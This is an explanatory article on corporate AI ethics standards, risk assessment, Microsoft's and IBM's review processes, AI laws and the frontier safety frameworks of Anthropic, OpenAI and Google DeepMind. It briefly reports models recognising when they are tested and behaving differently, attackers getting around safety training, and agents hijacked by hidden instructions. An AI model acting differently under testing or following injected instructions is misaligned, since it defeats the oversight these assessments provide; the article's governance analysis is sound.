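# Corporate AI Ethics Standards and Risk Assessment Obligations for AI Developers

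## What are AI ethics standards, safety commitments and risk assessments?

AI ethics standards are the rules that companies set for themselves for building and selling artificial intelligence. They range from a single page of values, such as fairness and privacy, to dozens of pages listing the tests that staff carry out before a release. A risk assessment is the process of identifying the harms an AI model or system could cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and deciding whether to accept them. Risk assessments were voluntary for years, but since 2025 laws in the European Union, some US states and parts of Asia have begun to require them, mainly from companies that build the most capable models and from organisations that use AI for decisions about people.

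Companies and journalists use the terms "ethics standard", "safety commitment" and "risk assessment" loosely. Following one rule from the vaguest kind of document to the most binding helps distinguish them. The rule used here is that a developer should test whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### The same rule as value, promise and law

AI principles are a company's short public statement of the values its AI work should respect. The cyberattack rule barely appears at this level. The nearest line in Google's *AI Principles* is a commitment to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" against harmful outcomes, but it doesn't specify a test or a result that would stop a launch. Outsiders can do little with the line except quote it back at Google. Google can also change its principles, and by February 2025 it had dropped a 2018 pledge not to design or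 deploy AI for weapons or surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

An internal standard turns principles into steps, documents and approvals that employees have to follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, summarises one from the chip maker NVIDIA. Staff score each model's risk from 1 to 5, considering risks such as cyber offence. For a model that scores 1 or 2, engineers document the test results. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit's leader, and a score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Managers enforce these rules. NVIDIA has published the scheme, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often a leader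 refuses approval.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, often to a government and alongside its competitors. Several developers made a set of these to the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The signatories promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack its models to find weaknesses, and close examination of whether a system could help someone discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. These promises are much more specific than Google's principle, but they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without red-teaming it and still kept its promise. For the second group of signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023)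 changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and that the White House set up no way to monitor these ones.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if, for instance, it can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously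 unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An advisory group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold to a model in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then unreleased, and that it was pausing internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet tighter security controls. Later that month, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded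 in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Three days later, Fadilpašić reported the model's release in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The written threshold appears to have affected OpenAI's decisions, since the company stopped part of a valuable project and told the public why. But OpenAI had also written the threshold and judged the results itself, though it said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to help with testing.

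Laws can make risk assessment mandatory. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from such models. A provider that skipped the cyberattack test could face a fine from the European Commission. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. "Frontier model" generally means one of the most capable general-purpose models, but the US state laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their counterpart to the EU's systemic risk is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to mass casualties or very large damage.

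In practice, the line between voluntary commitments and law is blurred. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers' frameworks, notes that legislation now uses these frameworks as a source and point of reference. A public authority may later hold a company to the wording of a threshold that the company set voluntarily.

### The parts of a risk assessment

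The vocabulary of risk assessment is older than AI and comes largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An assessor starts with a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm. In the running example, the hazard is the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This skill harms nobody by itself, so the assessor also needs a scenario, which is a chain of events leading from the hazard to harm. For example, a criminal gang might get access to the model, get around its safety training, use it to find a hole in a hospital's network and lock the patient records.

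Developers call mapping such chains threat modelling. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if its staff can describe a plausible causal path to severe harm and the outcome is new, meaning that people could not have brought it about with older tools, such as those of 2021. An attack that was already possible counts as new if it becomes much cheaper or if a less skilled attacker can carry it out.

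Assessors then rate each scenario's severity and likelihood. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack on one hospital would fall far short of that, and the company handles smaller harms through other safeguards. Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity because there is no track record of attacks using models that did not exist last year. Assessors therefore rely on indirect evidence from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and from red-teaming. Both can mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

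For example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use a model for an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The developer then adds a mitigation, a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of an attack, such as vetting users before giving them access to the model's cyber capabilities. If this prevents nine out of ten such attacks, the likelihood falls to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20 million a year. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk.

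The assessor cannot decide by arithmetic alone whether $20 million a year is tolerable. That decision requires an acceptance criterion, set in advance, for which risks the organisation will bear. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a number for likelihood or severity, like the ones above, while a capability threshold refers only to what the model can do. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers' frameworks, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. This is understandable, since a developer can test a capability but can only guess at a probability. However, readers who know which capabilities worry a company still cannot tell from its framework how much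 danger it is prepared to impose on other people.

Some companies instead assess only how much risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer compares its models with its rivals', total risk can rise substantially through increases that each look acceptable.

The order of these steps matters too. Sixteen companies signed pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they first set thresholds for intolerable risk, then apply mitigations, and go ahead only if they judge that the residual risk stays below the thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk that low, they are not to develop or deploy the model. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether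 a risk is acceptable. Developers make this judgement themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before a release. One candidate is the third-party audit, in which an independent body checks whether a company did what a law or its own policy requires.

### Assessing a model and assessing its use

The discussion so far concerns models, regardless of how people later use them. An impact assessment is a risk assessment centred on people's rights, safety or opportunities, usually for one use of a system. For example, an employer may use a model that passed its cyberattack tests to rank job applicants, but those tests don't show whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. Finding that out requires examining the system in its setting, including the data that goes in, the people it affects, and whether an applicant can challenge the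 result.

The two kinds of assessment tend to fall to different organisations. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it. A company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. Even specialists mix up the roles. Bengio and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, but that duty falls on certain deployers. Early pledges also blurred the distinction. The September 2023 version of the White House commitments acknowledged that responsibilities differ by role, yet all the signatories made the same promises. Wang and colleagues observe that some signatories promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although they largely did not develop models.

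The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but cannot foresee every use, while the deployer knows the use but often has little information about the model beyond the developer's published documentation. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider both a model's capabilities and the context in which it will operate. This is sensible but hard to do for a general-purpose product, whose buyers may include hospitals and hedge funds.

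### From principles to law, 2016 to 2026

Company principles came first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines worldwide and found that 88% were released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them, one more than government agencies. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 and fairness in 68, but the documents differed widely on what such terms meant and how to put them into practice.

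Companies then made commitments to governments. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. These commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Before hosting a summit in November 2023, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further, with each signatory voluntarily committing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. More organisations had signed by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

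Binding rules began to take effect around the time of the last of these promises. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI both took effect in January 2026.

### What people disagree about

People disagree about whether promises alone change what companies do. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and can apply across countries with very different legal systems. But a company can sign, carry out some or none of what it signed, and still take the credit. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues noted the suspicion that businesses used ethical principles to escape regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul pledges but added, in a statement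 quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Companies have complied unevenly with their safety commitments, and even consistent compliance would not show that the commitments changed their behavior. A company may sign a pledge to red-team its models because it already does so. Determining whether the pledge made a difference requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

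The other dispute is over whether compulsory assessments make AI safer or only produce paperwork. Supporters argue that developers have an incentive to release early, because they gain an edge over competitors and bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. A legal duty binds even developers that would not assess their models voluntarily. It can also give governments information about testing, which Bengio and colleagues report they mostly lack. Sceptics answer that a company can complete a required assessment and then release the same model it would have released anyway, especially where the tests are weak and the company chooses its own acceptance criterion. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the new laws were affecting company practice, let alone actual harm. Much probably depends on whether the developer finishes the assessment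 before deciding to release the model, and whether anyone who reads it has the power to delay the release.

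## How do companies turn ethical principles into daily practice?

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The company's principles almost certainly mention fairness, but its engineers need to know which groups of applicants to compare, how large a gap between them is too large, and who can stop the launch if the gap exceeds that limit. Large companies address such questions in internal standards, and Microsoft has published enough of its own to show how a CV ranker would move through the process.

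Version 2 of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) turns six principles into 17 goals, most of them with numbered requirements. Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard, so some of these goals and requirements may have changed. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the new version only in outline.

### A CV ranker in Microsoft's process

An employee starts by answering a few factual questions about the product, and software then assigns requirements based on its apparent risk. Microsoft simplified this intake for generative AI products over the past year, and staff submitted nearly 2,500 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Automatic routing leaves experts more time for difficult cases, but it depends on accurate answers. If a team describes a tool that ranks CVs as a document search feature, the software may assign lighter requirements than the product needs.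 Microsoft has added quality checks to the routing, presumably to catch such mistakes.

The team also completes an impact assessment, using a form that Microsoft (2022) published. For each intended use, the team lists the people affected and how each might benefit or be harmed. For the CV ranker, those people would include recruiters, employers and applicants. The team then describes predictable failures, such as a qualified applicant whom the tool ranks so low that no recruiter opens the CV. It also chooses one of five descriptions of the human role, which range from staff who only respond to system alerts to staff who must approve each result before it takes effect. This choice matters because the same model could suggest a reading order to a recruiter or automatically reject the bottom half of the pile.

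Reviewers must approve the form before development starts, when the design is still easy to change. The team updates the form at least once a year, whenever it adds a new use, and before each new release stage. At a minimum, the product manager confirms that the form is complete. This check is weak by itself because product managers usually want their products to ship, but each division can require further approvals.

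A CV ranker needs an additional review because it could affect people's access to employment. Microsoft calls this a Sensitive Use, a category that also covers systems that could cause serious physical or psychological injury or restrict human rights. The team must report the product to the Office of Responsible AI, a central group that can impose extra requirements. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, which may describe an older arrangement, describes how staff handled one such case, which involved face recognition. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee responsible for the subject, gathered the facts and checked similar past cases for guidance. If there was no precedent, or the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to a working group.

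Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. Product teams evidently use the procedure, but, as with NVIDIA's scheme, outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers changed or rejected a product.

The fairness tests come next. For systems that allocate jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities, the 2022 standard requires the team to choose which demographic groups to compare, including combinations such as older women, and to check whether its data represent them. The team then sets the largest acceptable difference between the rates at which the groups receive the opportunity. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, a difference of 6 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. If the team has set a maximum of 5 points, the tool misses its target. The team must then reconsider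 the training data, the model's features and what the model optimises for, and consult a lawyer about any trade-offs.

The standard sets no maximum gap that applies to every product. A team that expects a gap of 6 points could propose a limit of 8, and only an alert reviewer would object. Missing the target doesn't automatically stop a release. The team can document factors that it thinks justify the remaining gap, but it must then publish information about the gap for customers. If a product misses its criteria for human oversight, the team and reviewers agree on a plan to manage the problem until the team can fix it. For Sensitive Uses, the Office of Responsible AI helps make that plan. This flexibility is sensible for a company with thousands of products, but the result depends heavily on the teams and reviewers involved.

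The CV ranker could have equal shortlisting rates and still not be useful, so the team must also record how well the model's inputs and outputs represent what they are supposed to. A CV lists past jobs, which may be a poor guide to how someone would do a different one. Microsoft (2022) described applying this requirement to systems said to infer people's emotions, which it decided to analyse case by case. If the CV ranker's makers added a feature that scored applicants' enthusiasm on video, they would have to show that the score measured enthusiasm.

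Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, shows what a Sensitive Use review can lead to. Microsoft reviewed it because it can act on a user's behalf, and tested whether attackers could hijack it with instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The company made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing content, unless the user had already given permission, and built it to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. A limited group of customers got access in March 2026, and general release followed in June. Microsoft chose this case for its own report, so it probably isn't typical, but the safeguards are specific and customers can check some of them.

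The 2022 standard requires the team to monitor the product after release, repeat some of the tests, and give customers and the public ways to report problems. The team must also know how long it would take to withdraw the system or switch off a feature. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Such a channel suits researchers who find a software flaw, but it would probably catch few failures of a CV ranker, because rejected applicants rarely learn that a tool ranked their CVs, let alone that it ranked them wrongly. Only repeated tests on real applications would reliably reveal the gap.

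The rebuilt standard separates Microsoft's duties as a developer from its duties as a deployer. If Microsoft's human resources department bought the CV ranker from another company, staff would have to examine the seller's documentation, assess the risks of the planned use and record why they accepted the remaining risk. They could not proceed if the use fell into a restricted category. The standard also separates core requirements from those for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations, so that Microsoft can update one part without rewriting the rest.

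At Microsoft, a council of corporate vice presidents sits above the product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council and hold oversight meetings every quarter. A board committee also hears about progress. Senior executives can settle a dispute between an ethics reviewer and a product team, though they are also responsible for the company's revenue.

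### IBM's ethics board

IBM relies more visibly on a central committee. IBM (2024) describes an AI Ethics Board, formed in 2019, that reviews proposed uses of AI and can attach conditions to them. IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. A group of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps set the company's risk tolerance.

At IBM, the CV ranker's team would first meet a "focal point", an employee in its own business unit with training in AI ethics. The focal point would examine the tool's data, who would use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a different, harmful purpose. An employer might use a hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss. The focal point can settle simple cases and forwards difficult ones to the board. Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI* explains that IBM divides the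 work this way because one board cannot oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries.

IBM's public accounts explain who makes decisions, while Microsoft's 2022 standard also explains what teams must measure. A board can weigh unusual cases that a checklist doesn't cover, but outsiders cannot predict its decisions or tell whether it treats similar products alike. IBM's board includes the executive in charge of product management for data and AI software. Including such people makes the board's decisions harder for the business to ignore, but it also means that some members are judging products like those they are responsible for selling.

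### Who owns, checks and audits the risk

Banks and many other large firms divide these roles using the "three lines of defence" model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is the specialists in risk, law or ethics who advise and challenge the first. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine the work of both groups and report to the board of directors so that managers cannot easily hide the findings.

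For the CV ranker, the product team would compare the shortlisting rates, and an ethics specialist would ask whether a 5-point limit made sense. Some months later, an auditor would pick a sample of products and check whether the teams had run their tests and acted on the results. Microsoft's champions and IBM's focal points work close to the first line, and the two companies' central bodies do much of what a second line does. In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or AI labs had adopted the full model, although the large companies seemed to have internal auditors. If nobody audits the ethics process, a company depends on its reviewers to report their own failures.

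The model is popular elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and it did not prevent past financial scandals. Critics point out that the first line still has a profit motive, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. When several groups are in charge, each may also assume that another will catch the problem. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not match the actual risk.

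### What outside standards ask for

Companies can start from one of several published processes instead of inventing their own. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its main clauses cover leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex covers AI policies and impact assessment. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the company holds certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot.

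Certification shows that an auditor found the required procedures in the part of the company that the certificate covers, not that any particular product is fair or safe. The maker of the CV ranker could be certified even if the tool shortlisted women 6 points less often than men, as long as the company had assessed the gap and dealt with it under its own rules. An employer buying the tool should therefore check whether the certificate covers it, and ask for the test results either way.

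ISO/IEC 42005 covers AI impact assessments, including how to describe a system's actual and potential effects on people. It is guidance, so a company would use it to design an assessment form like Microsoft's rather than to earn a certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. It groups risk management under four headings, which Microsoft uses to organise its programme. For the CV ranker, "govern" would mean deciding who is responsible, and "map" would mean working out whom the tool affects and how. The team would "measure" the shortlisting rates and "manage" the gap by changing or withdrawing the tool. The framework gives companies a common vocabulary but leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

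The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, looks further beyond the company in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with harm to people, including harm involving suppliers or customers. The guidance suggests a questionnaire for every new AI system and a deeper investigation of any that show signs of high risk. It also recommends that companies involve workers and trade unions in drawing up policies, provide a procedure for staff complaints, and reward staff for following the policies, for instance through performance reviews. The OECD offers these as examples rather than a checklist. It also matches its steps to provisions in the ISO and NIST documents and many others, but warns that the matched provisions are not equivalent.

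*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Google, recommends that companies judge the severity of a harm as the United Nations' principles on business and human rights do, by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. The third test is particularly useful for software that ranks CVs, because a wrongly rejected applicant may never find out, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, someone else has the job.

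### What ethics staff report

In principle, a company has many ways to catch an unfair CV ranker, but studies of ethics staff suggest that they usually struggle to get colleagues to act on what they find. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees mostly described product teams as friendly and willing to help, but still struggled to get their recommendations carried out because leaders had not given them enough authority or resources.

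Ali and colleagues identify three obstacles. First, companies organise power and rewards around product launches. If an ethics specialist finds the 6-point gap two weeks before the CV ranker's release, fixing it means delaying a launch that many colleagues' bonuses may depend on. Second, the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. The company can count sales of the tool, but nobody can easily count the applicants whom a fairer version would have treated better. Third, companies reorganise frequently, so the manager who promised to fix the gap may be running a different team by spring. Ethics staff often had to rely on persuasion, and those who spoke up took personal risks, which were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

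The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, or those with the worst experiences may have been legally unable to.

However, other studies found similar problems. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", employees who handle ethical questions inside a company. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the study found that this work conflicted with three beliefs common in the industry: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people rise on merit, and that markets should decide. An ethics owner who shares these beliefs may look for a technical fix for the CV ranker and never ask whether the company should sell it. Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies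 often acted only under outside pressure, such as press coverage, and that no one was clearly responsible for work on fairness.

Product managers describe the same problem. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of how they use generative AI, found three main barriers to responsible use: uncertainty, a lack of incentives, and responsibility shared so widely that people assumed someone else was handling it. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers", meaning they expected to steer a product away from trouble but not to decide whether it should go ahead. If the ethics specialist can only advise and the product manager doesn't see stopping a launch as part of the job, an unfair CV ranker may go on sale without anyone deciding that it should.

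*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It reports that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional and routine, and companies use more toolkits and guidelines. But staff still lack training and consistent support from their organisations, and many tools don't fit the products they work on. More than half of its authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the field and some interest in how the field is perceived.

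The review also shows how narrow the evidence is. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine had any from Asia. Interviews were the most common method, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Weak authority and poor incentives are probably common problems, since so many separate interview studies report them. But these studies cannot show how often the problems lead to harmful products, or whether fixing them would make products safer. A survey cited by Ali and colleagues comes closer to measuring the consequences, with 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed saying they had made recommendations that clients or employers did not carry out.

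### Google's principles and their revision

Staff who want to stop a product are in a stronger position if they can point to a written rule, but the company can rewrite the rule. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google later dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

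Google removed all four limits on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, explained the decision in a company blog post. They argued that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and that its decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

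Google's argument has some force. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that withholding a system may not improve the outcome if another company supplies it instead. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a company should help arm a democracy. But the revision changed what others could hold Google to. Under the old text, an employee or journalist who learned of a weapons project could say it broke a promise. The new text refers to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and Google itself judges whether a project is consistent with them. No regulator or customer had to agree to the change. Microsoft is equally free to rewrite its internal standard, and seems to have used that freedom mostly to add requirements.

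### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call such efforts "ethics washing" when a company invents or exaggerates its concern for ethics to look responsible. Some go further and argue that hiring ethics researchers lets companies turn ethics from a challenge to their business into a benefit to their reputation. On this view, a company might publish a fairness principle, employ a respected specialist and still sell the CV ranker unchanged.

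The main reply is that failure doesn't prove insincerity. Ali and colleagues borrow the idea of "decoupling" from the study of organisations, where it means a mismatch between policies, daily practice and results. A head teacher can adopt a teaching policy in good faith and never learn that teachers ignore it. Decoupling can also occur when everyone follows the policy. The CV ranker's team might complete every form and run every test but still release a tool that treats women unfairly, because the team set the limit too high or tested on the wrong applicants. Research on organisations suggests that this is more likely where results are hard to measure, as in AI ethics.

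The charge seems fair against a company that publishes principles and assigns nobody to apply them, but it is too simple for Microsoft or IBM, which pay staff to run procedures that take up their engineers' time. Still, a company's sincerity does little to help the rejected applicant. Outsiders could judge more easily whether a review process changes products if companies published how many products their reviewers had delayed, altered or refused, the reasons, and how often senior executives had overruled the reviewers.

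## How do the safety frameworks of leading AI developers work?

Internal standards like Microsoft's cover thousands of products and mostly familiar harms, such as unfair hiring. A safety framework covers only a developer's few most capable models and a short list of disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers follow roughly the same sequence of steps when they apply their frameworks.

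A developer first chooses risk domains, the kinds of disaster it will look for. For each one, staff work out how a model could contribute to such a disaster and set a capability threshold at the point where it would be able to. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds, "Critical Capability Levels", as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

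Staff then test the model, trying to draw out everything it can do because a determined attacker would do the same. This process is known as elicitation. They might connect the model to hacking tools, give it more computing time, or let it make several attempts and keep the best. Without this effort, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic's public log of policy changes includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

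Next, staff compare the results with the threshold. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should give it warning before a model crosses the actual threshold between rounds of testing. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, usually involving safeguards. But if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

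Safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, since a thief could strip out its safety training. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations or vetting customers. For a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind's staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone with authority then decides whether to release the model, and staff revisit the assessment if incidents or new abilities undermine it.

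### What most frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It has a stake in the idea because it proposed this kind of policy in 2023, but the comparison is largely quotations from the companies' texts.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Fewer frameworks include the more demanding elements. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven express an intention to elicit a model's full abilities.

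The most serious gap is probably the shortage of commitments to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing, because a threshold is of little use if weak tests underestimate what the model can do. Amazon and xAI also had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, which matters because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since.

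The frameworks most often cover the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They cover automated research because a model that greatly sped up the development of its successors could bring on the other dangers before anyone was ready for them.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, three months after Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company does not appear to have published the revision that it promised in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The three companies have set thresholds for different risks:

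| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical | One critical level and one lower "tracked" level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
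| Models acting against their developers' intentions | One threshold | None | One tracked level |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | None | One critical level, marked exploratory |

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks can halt a model's development. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security at its own critical level. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage if a model were stolen, and that stricter measures would slow innovation.

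Anthropic's safety policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help design novel biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer have security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of dangerous use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in certain cases, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

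At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They base it on a Risk Report, an assessment of the company's models published every three to six months. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. A stronger check is sensible here because any company in a race can make that argument. Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, but it doesn't require special approval when they do.

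OpenAI's senior managers make decisions on the advice of an internal group, so the staff who prepare the evidence also influence those decisions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the people or committee involved, so outsiders cannot tell from its framework who is responsible for a release.

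None of the three frameworks gives an outside reviewer the power to block a release. Anthropic must get an external review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed so much from the public Risk Report that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Google DeepMind involves outside experts where it considers this necessary. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

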